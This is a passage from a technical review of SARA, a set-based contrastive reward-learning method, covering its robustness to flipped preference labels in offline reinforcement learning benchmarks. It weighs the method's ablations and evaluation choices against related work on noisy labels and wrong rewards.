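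The last column concerns sampling error. Flips shrink the distance between the two means to $(1-2f)$ of its original length but don't reduce the spread of the clips perpendicular to the line between them. The error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clips, so estimating the direction equally well takes $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many labels. Flips reduce the information in a nearly even Bradley-Terry pair by the same factor. Averaging therefore doesn't save labels under noise, and any advantage it has must come from being hard to overfit.

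A matching theorem exists. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, studied the "unhinged" loss $1-yv$, where $y$ is a label of $+1$ or $-1$ and $v$ is the model's score. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the best weights for a feature vector $\Phi(x)$ are

$$w^*=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb E\left[y\,\Phi(x)\right]$$

This model scores an item by its total similarity to the positive examples minus its total similarity to the negative ones. The formula is close to SARA's original reward, which had both terms. Random flips multiply every score by $1-2f$ and change nothing else. van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that, apart from scaling and shifting, no other convex loss has this strong form of robustness. Their bound on the extra classification errors grows by a factor of $1/(1-2f)$, which is 1.7 when 20% of labels are flipped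 and 5 when 40% are.

They contrast this with a 2010 result by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, who showed that for some datasets that a straight line can separate perfectly, any amount of random label flipping reduces a linear model trained with a standard convex loss to guessing. The logistic loss is one of these losses, and a Bradley-Terry model with linear features is a logistic regression on the differences between two options. In simulations on such a dataset with 800 training examples, a model trained with the hinge loss (the standard loss of a support vector machine) misclassified 21% of test items at a flip rate of 20% and 42% at 40%. A model trained with the unhinged loss misclassified none at either rate.

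Averaging can reduce accuracy when the labels are clean. On one of four real datasets that van Rooyen and colleagues report, the unhinged loss misclassified 19% of items with clean labels, against 5% for the hinge loss. At a flip rate of 20%, the unhinged loss still misclassified 19%, while the hinge loss had risen to 21%. A plain average sets each feature's weight from the means alone, so it can't give more weight to features that matter more than their averages indicate.

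The same paper contains the strongest reason to doubt that pairs are the problem. van Rooyen and colleagues show that, with a strong enough penalty on large weights, the solution for any smooth standard convex loss points in nearly the same direction as the unhinged one. It is worth working through what this means for a Bradley-Terry reward that is linear in a fixed embedding. When all the score gaps are small, the loss on a gap $v$ is approximately $\ln 2 - v/2$, a straight line. Minimising the average of this line plus the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ gives

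$$w\approx\frac{1}{2\lambda}\left(\tilde\mu_p-\tilde\mu_n\right)$$

because the average of winner minus loser over all pairs equals the average winner minus the average loser. A heavily regularised Bradley-Terry model therefore computes the same difference of means as a method that breaks up the pairs. The first step of training from zero weights moves in the same direction, so stopping early has a similar effect. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* lists the unhinged loss among the symmetric losses that one can apply directly to pairs.

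If averaging explains SARA's results, PT might gain much of the same protection from a stronger weight penalty or a shorter training run. Rajaram and colleagues don't report trying either. They trained SARA with a low learning rate, falling from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$, and limited its output to 16 numbers, both of which may reduce memorising.

### An encoder trained on the wrong labels

The calculation above assumes that the embedding stays fixed while the labels change, but SARA's encoder learns from the flipped labels. A wrong label therefore affects both the membership of the preferred set and the embedding SARA uses to measure similarity.

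In the worst case, the encoder memorises every label. It then places every clip marked "preferred" near $z_p^*$, including the mislabelled ones, and recordings that resemble a mislabelled clip receive a high reward. Averaging doesn't prevent this, because the encoder has already positioned the mislabelled clips according to their labels. With a fixed embedding, the distance between the preferred and non-preferred means should shrink to $1-2f$ times its noise-free value as labels are flipped, whereas with full memorisation it shouldn't shrink. These distances are a by-product of training, but Rajaram and colleagues don't report them.

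Research on images gives little reason to think that the contrastive loss solves this problem. In *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a condition under which a contrastive loss tolerates random label errors. InfoNCE, the family that includes SARA's loss, does not meet it. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on two kinds of representations of the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One kind came from supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together pictures with the same label, and the other came from SimCLR, which ignores labels and pulls together altered copies of the same picture. The supervised version did better when few labels were wrong, but its accuracy dropped severely as the error rate rose.

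SARA is supervised in this sense, since the labels determine which vectors it pulls together. This evidence suggests that contrastive training on noisy labels is a disadvantage, and that replacing PT's loss with a contrastive one wouldn't be enough to explain SARA's stability.

The set encoder considerably changes the effect of a wrong label, though. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, a wrong label pulls one image into the wrong class. SARA pulls together vectors that each summarise a large group of clips, most of which are still correctly labelled. The noise therefore affects the loss by diluting each group, and almost never by creating a false category.

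Cui and colleagues also mention earlier work on images that reduced overfitting to wrong labels by pulling each picture only towards those pictures of its class that were already its nearest neighbours. SARA's set encoder would do something similar if it gave little weight to unusual clips, as Rajaram and colleagues propose. The image results also mean that any explanation based on contrastive training depends mostly on the set encoder.

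### Removing the set encoder

Rajaram and colleagues tested the set encoder by building a variant without it, called BT Contrastive. It applies the contrastive loss to the vectors of individual clips, then uses the original pairs to fit a Bradley-Terry reward to those vectors. They matched the capacity of its encoder to SARA's and ran it on the four hopper and walker2d datasets with 10%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped, over eight seeds.

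The variant did much worse than SARA on the two medium-replay datasets. At a flip rate of 20%, it scored 64.2 on hopper against SARA's 82.9, and 57.2 on walker2d against 76.3. Both gaps are roughly twice the upper bound on their standard error. On the two medium-expert datasets, the methods were within five points of each other at every flip rate. Rajaram and colleagues conclude from the ablation that set-level encoding is the key to SARA's robustness.

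SARA's scores drop more than those of BT Contrastive, the variant without sets, as the flip rate rises. On hopper medium-replay, SARA fell from 83.7 to 65.8 between 10% and 40%, while BT Contrastive fell from 65.2 to 60.0. On walker2d medium-replay, SARA fell by 9.9 points and BT Contrastive by 1.2. The averages over all four datasets, calculated from the published returns, show the same pattern. These results suggest that the sets don't protect against wrong labels, since removing them would then hurt more at higher flip rates.

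| Flip rate | SARA | BT Contrastive | PT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.9 | 80.4 | 87.3 |
| 20% | 88.2 | 79.4 | 74.8 |
| 40% | 81.6 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| Fall from 10% to 40% | 7.2 | 2.2 | 20.6 |

Removing the sets lowered scores overall but didn't make them fall more steeply as label noise increased. On hopper medium-replay, the difference between SARA's drop and the variant's could easily be due to chance, since individual runs of the variant varied by more than 20 points. So the ablation doesn't show that the sets make SARA less robust to noise, and it gives no evidence that they make it more robust.

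BT Contrastive fits a Bradley-Terry reward to pairs with flipped labels, as PT does, yet its score fell 18 points less than PT's as the flip rate rose from 10% to 40%. That difference is over two and a half times the upper bound on its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence that PT's losses don't follow from the Bradley-Terry formula alone. One plausible cause is that BT Contrastive's reward works on a compact vector for each clip, which may leave less room for memorising than PT's larger network. However, there is no run of BT Contrastive with unflipped labels. It may have already lost many points by the time the flip rate reached 10%, which could also explain its smaller drop afterwards.

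The ablation also changes two components at once. It removes the set encoder and replaces the cosine reward with a Bradley-Terry reward, which reintroduces preference pairs. The 19-point gap on hopper at 20% could come from either change or from both together.

On hopper medium-expert with 20% label noise, BT Contrastive scored 86.9 and SARA 85.2. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that the dataset's many expert trajectories help BT Contrastive, and cite Sun and colleagues' finding that Bradley-Terry models do well when annotation quality is high. But that finding doesn't apply here, because a fifth of the labels are wrong by design, even though half the trajectories are expert.

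Rajaram and colleagues ran a second experiment on hopper medium-replay with the original labels, varying $k$, the number of subsets into which SARA splits each category during training. A larger $k$ leaves fewer clips in each subset. When every subset holds a single clip, the method is ordinary contrastive learning on individual clips.

| Subsets per category | Clips per subset, roughly | Average return |
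|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 84.7 ± 3.1 |
| 3 | 167 | 85.0 ± 3.3 |
| 4 | 125 | 84.5 ± 4.0 |
| 16 | 31 | 76.8 ± 18.9 |

The paper describes the 7.9-point drop at a subset size of 16 as significant. The upper bound on its standard error is 6.8, so the drop could easily be chance, although the much larger spread suggests that some runs did go badly. More importantly, the experiment was run without flipping any labels. If large sets helped only by outvoting wrong labels, their size should matter little when the labels are mostly right. A real drop would therefore mean that large sets also help in another way, perhaps by reducing the influence of poor clips that enter the preferred set by beating worse ones. Repeating the experiment with a fifth of the labels flipped would be a much better test of the effect of noise. If the consensus explanation is right, returns would then fall faster as the subsets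 get smaller.

### The cosine reward

The simplest of the rival explanations is that SARA's reward is bounded. It can't exceed 1 for any step, even if noisy labels have badly distorted the encoder. PT's reward has no such limit, so a few memorised labels could produce very large rewards for particular movements, and IQL might then learn a policy that favours them.

Two details weaken this explanation. Rajaram and colleagues pass all the learned rewards through the normalisation functions that Kim and colleagues wrote for PT. If such a function only shifts and rescales the rewards, it removes differences in overall size before IQL trains on them, though a few extreme values would still stand out. Bounding the reward at each step also does little to stop a Bradley-Terry model from memorising. With rewards between −1 and 1, the total rewards of two 100-step clips can differ by up to 200, and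 a difference of 6 is enough for 99.8% confidence.

Bounded scores matter in the theory of averaging because the unhinged loss keeps falling as scores grow. Without a limit it has no minimum, so van Rooyen and colleagues restrict the range of the scores. Cosines are already bounded. The bound may therefore be more a condition for averaging to work than a separate source of robustness, and the two are hard to test separately within SARA.

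The other property of the reward is its target. SARA pays for similarity to the preferred set, but on hopper medium-replay this turns out not to matter. Rajaram and colleagues tried the general form $\alpha\cos(z,z_p^*)-\beta\cos(z,z_n^*)$ with four choices of weights, again with the original labels:

| Weight on preferred ($\alpha$) | Weight on non-preferred ($\beta$) | Average return |
|---|---|---|
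| 1 | 0 | 84.7 ± 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 84.2 ± 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 84.0 ± 4.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 83.9 ± 3.3 |

With the weights in the last row, the reward does not use the preferred set. It rewards the agent only for behaving differently from the rejected clips, and the agent performs as well as before.

This could happen because the contrastive loss pushes the two set vectors apart. If they end up pointing in opposite directions, then $-\cos(z,z_n^*)$ equals $\cos(z,z_p^*)$ for every trajectory, so all four rewards are the same apart from their scale and the experiment can't distinguish them. Training may stop before that point, because at a temperature of 0.1 the loss is already below 0.0001 when the two vectors are perpendicular. Measuring the cosine between $z_p^*$ and $z_n^*$ would settle the question. If it is near −1, the tilt in the earlier table doesn't arise, but if it is near 0, the choice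 of weights could matter a great deal once labels are flipped. Equal weights should then be the safest, because flipping labels doesn't change the direction of the difference between the means.

Either way, the result counts against the idea that closeness to good behaviour produces the difference. The reward seems to require a direction that separates winners from losers, which a classifier or a Bradley-Terry model can also supply.

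### Ablations that would separate the explanations

The contrastive loss can act on sets or on single clips, and the reward can be a cosine or a Bradley-Terry score. SARA and BT Contrastive are two of the four possible combinations, and nobody has reported results for the other two under flipped labels. The table adds four more variants, each of which isolates one explanation for the difference.

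| Variant | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Single-clip contrastive encoder, cosine to the average preferred clip | Whether sets matter during training |
| Set-trained encoder, Bradley-Terry reward on its vectors | Whether the cosine reward matters |
| PT's network trained to classify single clips as preferred or not | Whether dropping the pairs is enough |
| PT with its output limited to the range −1 to 1 | Whether the bound is enough |
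| PT with a strong weight penalty or early stopping | Whether less memorising is enough |
| Difference of means on an encoder trained without labels | Whether averaging works when wrong labels can't affect the embedding |

The single-clip encoder with a cosine reward would be the most informative variant, because it differs from SARA only in the use of sets and from BT Contrastive only in the reward. If it stayed near 83 on hopper medium-replay with 20% of labels flipped, the sets would be unnecessary and the cosine reward would explain most of the gap. If it dropped to about 64, the result would support the conclusion of Rajaram and colleagues, which their own ablation does not. Each variant also needs a run at 0% to distinguish a method that resists noise from one that is worse even with clean labels. Testing one variant on one dataset with eight seeds at flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40% means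 training 24 policies, which takes about 84 GPU hours.

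## Whether policy returns reveal the quality of the reward

The comparisons so far judge each learned reward by the policy that IQL trains on it, but a good policy doesn't always mean the reward was good. A third view of the robot experiments is that their returns can't be used to rank reward models by robustness at all. Some of Rajaram and colleagues' published results support this view.

On kitchen partial, policies trained on the environment's true reward averaged 44.9, while those trained on PT's learned reward scored 59.5 with no labels flipped. With 40% of labels flipped, PT, PT+ADT and SARA all scored above 50. The true-reward scores had a standard deviation of 31.4, so part of PT's lead may be due to chance. But if a reward learned from heavily corrupted labels does at least as well as the true one, returns on this task are a poor measure of the damage those labels do.

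On walker2d medium-expert with 40% of labels flipped, PT's reward had a weak negative correlation with the true reward (−0.14). The policy still scored 93.7, close to expert level.

The first version of the paper also includes an experiment with scripted labels, in which a program labels whichever clip has the higher total true reward as preferred. These labels contain no errors by the standard used to score the policies.

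| Task | True reward | PT | PT+ADT | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 92.3 | 38.4 | 70.6 | 32.8 | 87.4 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 80.8 | 63.0 | 87.0 | 102.2 | 96.4 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 77.5 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 52.3 | 76.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 107.6 | 109.8 | 109.7 | 108.8 | 108.9 |
| Kitchen partial | 44.9 | 68.3 | 62.6 | 38.3 | 56.1 |
| Kitchen mixed | 54.0 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 44.8 | 49.8 |
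| Average | 76.2 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 79.2 |

When no labels are wrong, PT averages 67.3, almost the same as its 67.0 on human labels with a fifth of them flipped. SARA leads PT by 11.9 points, slightly more than its 10.6-point lead with the flipped labels. A gap as large as the one Rajaram and colleagues attribute to label noise therefore also appears without that noise.

Most of it again comes from the hopper. On hopper medium-replay, PT scored 38.4 with error-free scripted labels and 49.8 with flipped human ones. Chance could explain the difference between those two scores, but both are far below the 92.3 from the true reward. ADT raised PT's score on this dataset by 32 points, even though every label it discarded was correct. PT's training seems to be fragile on the hopper even without wrong labels. That still favours SARA as the steadier method, but it weakens the case that flipped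 labels caused PT's collapse.

### Why offline training tolerates a wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents to study the effect of wrong rewards. They used five offline algorithms, including IQL, on D4RL walking tasks and on Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. They replaced the true reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, or the negative of the true reward. On many datasets the resulting policies were still good, and a few beat policies trained on the true reward.

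Their explanation starts with the caution built into offline algorithms. An agent that can't try anything new has no evidence about actions missing from its dataset, so these algorithms penalise actions that may lead somewhere unrecorded. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently cautious algorithm approximately solves the problem

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c}\le 0$$

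where $V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}$ is the long-run total of the wrong reward $\tilde r$ under policy $\pi$, and $c$ is 1 for any state and action absent from the data and 0 otherwise. The constraint says that the agent must never leave the recorded behaviour. If every policy that obeys it happens to be good, the choice of reward hardly matters.

Hopper and walker2d recordings end when the robot falls. The robot has to stay upright to remain in recorded situations for a long time, and in most of these datasets the longer recordings also have higher returns. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. They found it weaker in the medium-replay datasets, which contain many different ways of staying upright, some poor. They report that policies trained on wrong rewards generally did worse on those datasets than policies trained on the true reward.

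Their proofs don't cover IQL, but if the reward is zero everywhere, all recorded actions have the same estimated value, so IQL weights them equally and becomes plain imitation. The table shows how many steps the robots stayed upright, out of a maximum of 1,000 per episode, on the four walking datasets that SARA's experiments also use.

| Training | Hopper medium-replay | Hopper medium-expert | Walker2d medium-replay | Walker2d medium-expert |
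|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no reward | 345 | 542 | 313 | 977 |
| IQL, zero reward | 223 | 535 | 314 | 989 |
| IQL, random reward | 22 | 581 | 211 | 809 |
| IQL, negated reward | 88 | 883 | 120 | 857 |
| IQL, true reward | 599 | 980 | 660 | 1,000 |
| IQL, true reward, falls removed | 101 | 735 | 42 | 334 |

With a zero reward, IQL came within 12 steps of imitation on three of the four datasets. On walker2d medium-expert, the robot stayed up almost to the end with the zero reward, and for 857 steps even with the negated reward. These results make PT's score of 93.7 with a slightly negative correlation much less surprising, since that dataset contains so many expert runs that imitation alone can produce a good policy.

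The two medium-replay datasets look far more sensitive to the reward, probably in part because, when Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards, they also removed the transitions in which the robot falls. Removing those transitions while keeping the true reward (last row) cut IQL's episodes from 599 steps to 101 on hopper medium-replay, and from 660 to 42 on walker2d medium-replay. Li and colleagues also tried four hyperparameter settings of IQL for each dataset and reward and kept the one with the best true score, which makes the wrong rewards look a little better than they would to someone without access to that score.

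Even so, these results help show which of SARA's wins are more informative. With 20% of labels flipped, SARA leads PT by 33 points on hopper medium-replay, where imitation does badly, so that lead is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the benchmark. On hopper medium-expert with 40% flipped, PT scores 53.1, which is roughly what a robot would score if it imitated the data and stayed up for half an episode, so PT's reward may have been contributing nothing by then. A score near 109 on walker2d medium-expert doesn't show that the reward is good, though a score well below that may be evidence that it is harmful.

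The survival argument doesn't carry over directly to the kitchen tasks, which have no fall to avoid and which Li and colleagues didn't test. Their results suggest that halfcheetah, a simulated running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, would be a sharper walking test. On all its datasets except the expert one, policies trained with wrong rewards in most cases did about as well as imitation or worse. On the medium-expert dataset, scores fell as the reward moved further from the true one. Rajaram and colleagues didn't include this robot.

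Li and colleagues recommend that researchers train with wrong rewards as well as the true one, so that readers can see how much of a score depends on the reward. Training with zero reward on SARA's six datasets, with eight seeds each, would produce 48 policies and take about 168 GPU hours. The resulting scores would give each task a lower baseline to compare with the upper baseline from the true reward.

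### Datasets on which the reward matters more

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) draw a stronger conclusion from the same work, arguing that D4RL can't properly test how well a method learns rewards. They built new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots. The main datasets hold everything that an online agent recorded while it was learning. A program used the true reward to label pairs of segments, marking pairs with similar rewards as ties, and the researchers trained the policies with IQL.

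On eight Meta-World tasks, IQL succeeded in 86% of attempts on average with the true reward and 41% with PT's reward, fitted to 500 labels. On the box-closing task, it succeeded in 93.4% with the true reward and 0.3% with PT's. PT did no better on average with 1,000 labels, at 39%. But on SARA's six D4RL datasets, PT with unflipped human labels did about as well as the true reward.

A useful test needs a large gap between true and learned rewards, so that there is room to measure an improvement from a better reward. Using Meta-World doesn't guarantee this gap. Li and colleagues built their own Meta-World datasets, in which a successful recording ends with a signal that the task is finished, and found that agents could often succeed with wrong rewards. The gap depends more on how researchers collect and mark the recordings than on which robot they choose.

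Choi and colleagues' own method, LiRE, places each new segment in a ranked list by binary search, comparing it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the correct half, and so on. It then fits a pairwise model to every pair that the list implies. With 500 judgements, it succeeded in 75% of attempts. When Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the judgements, LiRE's success rate fell less than that of the same kind of model trained on separately drawn pairs. On the lever-pulling task, LiRE with 30% flipped beat the other model with none flipped. This is a fairly demanding test, because one wrong judgement early in a binary search can send a segment to the wrong half of the list. Since both models use pairs, LiRE's results are further evidence that pairwise comparison can withstand random flips. Nobody has reported SARA's results on these datasets, where its advantage would be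 much easier to interpret.

Their experiments also show that returns depend on more than whether the reward ranks clips correctly. In place of the exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula, LiRE uses the summed rewards themselves:

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]=\frac{\hat r(\sigma^1)}{\hat r(\sigma^1)+\hat r(\sigma^0)}$$

with every $\hat r$ kept positive. In the ideal case this amounts to taking the exponential of the usual fitted score, which leaves the order of the segments unchanged but stretches the differences among the best ones. For the simple reward network without memory, trained on independent pairs, the change raised the success rate from 50% to 77% on the dial-turning task and from 51% to 70% on lever-pulling. A better return can therefore come from a more convenient scale rather than from more accurate preferences.

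### Correlation with the true reward

One response to these concerns is to compare the rewards directly. In their revision, Rajaram and colleagues report the correlation between each learned reward and the true reward. SARA's average correlation is higher than those of PT and PT+ADT in every row of their results. Some of these correlations appear beside the returns in the table.

| Dataset | Reward | Correlation | Return |
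|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium-expert | SARA, lowest flip rate | 0.84 | 108–109 |
| | SARA, 40% flipped | 0.51 | 109 |
| | PT, 40% flipped | −0.14 | 93.7 |
| Hopper medium-replay | SARA, lowest flip rate | 0.39 | about 84 |
| | SARA, 40% flipped | 0.02 | 65.8 |

This is good evidence that SARA's better returns aren't only an accident of offline training. Label noise still reduced the correlation of SARA's reward by a third or more on each dataset, though on walker2d medium-expert this didn't affect the return. The correlations also vary widely between seeds, so some of SARA's leads in individual rows may not be reliable.

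Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward doesn't always track policy returns. On hopper medium-replay with 40% label noise, SARA's reward was practically uncorrelated with the true one, yet the policy averaged 65.8. Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls from the same dataset and trained an IQL agent on random rewards, and the agent fell after 22 steps. Either SARA's reward contained something useful that the correlation missed, or the recorded falls provided much of the guidance for SARA's policy.

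There are good reasons why a correlation over single transitions could miss something. SARA's reward at step $t$ rates the whole trajectory up to that point, whereas the environment's reward rates only the current step. Suppose that the true reward at each step is a part that stays fixed for the whole recording plus a part that fluctuates independently from step to step, and that a perfect history-based reward equals the average true reward so far. If the fixed part accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance, the correlation at step $t$ is

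$$\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{t}}$$

At step 100 this is 0.84 if $\rho$ is 70%, but only 0.40 if $\rho$ is 15%. Walker2d medium-expert mixes two groups of runs of different quality, so a large $\rho$ is plausible there. A hopper speeds up and slows down within every hop, which would make $\rho$ smaller. SARA's 0.39 on the hopper may therefore be close to the best such a reward could achieve, and correlations from different datasets aren't comparable. Differences between datasets can't explain the fall from 0.39 to 0.02, because the recordings stayed the same.

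PT's reward also depends on history, so the comparison with SARA is fairer than it looks from the raw numbers. If anything, the comparison puts SARA at a disadvantage, because SARA's encoder averages over all timesteps, while PT produces a separate output for each step and can follow the current step more closely.

The correlation has a deeper problem that affects both methods. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and change the reward to

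$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards count for less. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel except at the ends, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. But a large enough $\Phi$ can push the correlation between $r'$ and $r$ close to zero. A low correlation is therefore compatible with a perfectly good reward.

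Adding a constant, by contrast, leaves the correlation at exactly 1 but can change the best policy when episodes end early. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward of 1 per step gives a discounted return of about 100 to a hopper that stays up for 1,000 steps and about 39 to one that falls after 50. With a constant reward of −1, the hopper does best by falling immediately. Whether a learned reward is mostly positive after normalisation could therefore affect the hopper and walker2d returns considerably, and correlations would not show this.

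Comparing total rewards over short segments would remove some of the mismatch in timing. Choi and colleagues do this with 25-step segments, and their plots show a closer match to the true reward when the model learns from ranked lists. For SARA and PT, making this comparison on held-out clips would also test the rewards on the unit that people judged.

### How the reported scores are chosen

The returns also depend on when researchers measure the policy. Rajaram and colleagues run ten test episodes after every five epochs of policy training and take a running mean of the latest eight rounds, or 80 episodes. They average the resulting curve over the eight seeds and report its highest point. They follow a procedure by Joey Hejna and colleagues and apply it to every method, including IQL with the true reward.

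Averaging over the seeds before taking the maximum is more careful than taking each seed's maximum, because the seeds usually peak at different times. Choosing the maximum still requires the true return, which someone with only preference labels wouldn't have. It also favors unstable methods. If a curve varies around a steady level with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of ten independent readings will be about 4.6 points above that level on average. A policy that learns well and then deteriorates is also scored at its peak. PT's runs vary somewhat more than SARA's, so this rule may have raised PT's score more and made the gap look smaller than it was. Choi and colleagues instead average the scores of the last five policies of each run, so they don't use the true return to choose which policies to report.

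Rajaram and colleagues vary the length of SARA's encoder training by dataset and give no rule for choosing it, so the choice could have favoured SARA. If they chose it by comparing returns, they used the true reward to help decide how long SARA should learn from the labels. That would matter most under noise, because longer training gives an encoder more time to memorise wrong labels. They could avoid the problem by choosing the number of epochs on held-out preference labels with the same flip rate, and by reporting every policy at the end of its training.

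## Inconsistent, tied and scarce labels

Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA only against random flips. Real labellers can also share biases, rate clips as equal, disagree about the goal and provide only a hundred judgements. SARA's advantage at a 20% flip rate may not hold in any of these cases.

### Labellers with habits

B-Pref, a benchmark that Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2021, replaces the human labeller with a program that knows the true reward and distorts its answers in a chosen way. One of its simulated teachers reverses a fixed share of answers at random, as Rajaram and colleagues do. A short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. Instead of adding up the rewards $r_t$ of a clip with $H$ steps, it compares

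$$\sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and a clip has 100 steps, the last 14 steps carry about half of the total weight. A hopper that runs well for 80 steps and then stumbles will usually lose to one that stumbles first and finishes well.

Two further teachers withhold a preference when they aren't confident. One says "equal" when the two totals are close, and the other skips a pair when both clips are poor. Skipping could help SARA by keeping poor clips that beat even poorer ones out of its preferred set. If pairs are random and labels are perfect, skipping every pair with both clips below the median would lose a quarter of the labels and remove every below-median clip from the preferred set.

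The short-sighted teacher is the more worrying case, because its mistakes all favour the same kind of clip. For pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the embedding of the clip that is really better minus that of the other clip, and let $f_i$ be the chance that the label is wrong. If the embedding is fixed, the expected difference between the preferred and non-preferred means is

$$\tilde\mu_p-\tilde\mu_n=\mathbb E\left[(1-2f_i)\,d_i\right]$$

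If $f_i$ is the same for every pair, the errors only shrink the difference, as in the earlier derivation for random flips. If $f_i$ varies with the content of the clips, the errors can also change the direction of the difference, and any kind of pair that labellers get wrong more than half the time contributes to it with the wrong sign.

Suppose each hopper clip is either steady (+1) or unsteady (−1) and goes either far (+1) or a short way (−1). Suppose also that steadiness should decide every comparison. In 80 of 100 pairs, a steady clip that goes far is paired with an unsteady one that goes a short way. In the other 20, a steady clip that goes a short way is paired with an unsteady one that goes far. Labellers who look only at distance get those 20 pairs wrong, so their error rate is 20%.

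| Labels | Wrong labels | Preferred mean (steadiness, distance) | Cosine, steady but short | Cosine, unsteady but far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | (1, 0.6) | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Random flips | 20% | (0.6, 0.36) | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Everyone judges by distance | 20% | (0.6, 1) | −0.24 | 0.24 |

Random flips leave both cosines unchanged, but the shared habit reverses them. The habit is part of the preferred mean, so more labels from the same people would not correct it. If some labellers judge correctly and others judge by distance, the ranking reverses once more than half of the labels come from those who judge by distance. A consensus vector therefore helps when mistakes are scattered or when only a minority shares them.

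A trained encoder could make this worse. In the last row, distance separates the two sets perfectly and steadiness separates them only 80% of the time, so the contrastive loss favours distance. Attention is unlikely to help, because the 20 wrongly preferred clips look alike and so don't stand out. A Bradley-Terry model has no advantage here, because everyone makes the same mistake. It would learn the same wrong rule from these labels, and a filter that drops high-loss labels would remove none of them.

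The pen-human labels may contain such a pattern. Yang and colleagues found that 60% of them contradict the true reward, whereas pure guessing would produce about half. With at most 100 labelled pairs, 60% is no more than two standard errors above guessing, so this only hints at a shared criterion.

### Noise that depends on the clips

The most thorough test of content-dependent errors in this setting is by Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three simulated robots (a walker, a running half-cheetah and a quadruped) online, with preferences from a program that knew the true reward. They then corrupted 10% to 40% of the labels in several ways:

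- Similarity noise puts the errors on pairs that look alike, with the chance of a flip falling as the distance between the clips grows. They measured distance either on the raw recordings or on the compressed codes of an autoencoder.
- Magnitude noise puts them on pairs that differ greatly in the size of the motor torques, on the idea that violent movement confuses people.
- Margin noise flips the pairs whose predicted returns are closest under the current reward model.
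- Hybrid noise adds a similarity or magnitude score to the reward model's uncertainty and flips the pairs with the highest total.

They mainly tested RIME, the filter for labels that contradict the reward model's confident predictions. The next table shows RIME's published returns, averaged over the three robots.

| Noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 692 | 505 | 383 | 177 |
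| Similarity, raw distance | 602 | 501 | 371 | 240 |
| Similarity, autoencoder | 629 | 554 | 420 | 146 |
| Magnitude | 705 | 579 | 427 | 164 |
| Margin | 642 | 490 | 292 | 79 |
| Hybrid, raw distance | 550 | 466 | 273 | 87 |
| Hybrid, autoencoder | 640 | 473 | 283 | 152 |
| Hybrid, magnitude | 576 | 456 | 290 | 76 |

Li, Kethireddy and Das conclude that RIME can't handle feature-dependent noise as well as uniform noise. They stress that at a 10% error rate, feature-dependent noise gave lower returns than uniform flips in 83% of cases. Those cases include adversarial noise they designed to get past RIME's filter. At 20%, the flip rate at which SARA's lead over PT is largest, feature-dependent noise gave lower returns in only 11 of 24 cases. The damage is clearest at 40%, where margin noise and two of the hybrids lowered returns by about 90 to 100 points more than uniform flips did. Those gaps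 are at least two and a half times their standard errors, even though each figure comes from only five runs per robot.

The magnitude hybrid may be less damaging than it looks. Its weighting varies from 0.1 to 0.9 across robots and error rates, and if Li, Kethireddy and Das chose those weights after seeing the returns, they selected the most damaging version each time.

They also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF (which adds labels generated by its own reward model) and RUNE (which explores where the reward model is uncertain), none of which has a noise filter. RIME came first in 6% of the noise conditions on the half-cheetah, 37% on the walker and 44% on the quadruped. If the four methods were equally good, one would expect each to come first in 25% of conditions, so RIME did badly only on the half-cheetah. SURF often did worst, perhaps because it multiplies the teacher's mistakes, and RUNE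 was the most stable.

All four methods fit Bradley-Terry rewards, so the study doesn't test a similarity reward, but the formula for the difference in means allows some predictions about one. When errors fall on clips that look alike, $d_i$ is small, so a consensus vector should barely change. Magnitude noise should be worse for SARA because it puts the errors on the pairs whose torques differ most, which could reverse the vector's torque component. RIME handled magnitude noise better than uniform flips at rates up to 30%, perhaps because the errors follow a detectable pattern. SARA and RIME may therefore fail on different kinds of noise, and testing SARA with these noise functions would be much more informative than testing it with more random flips.

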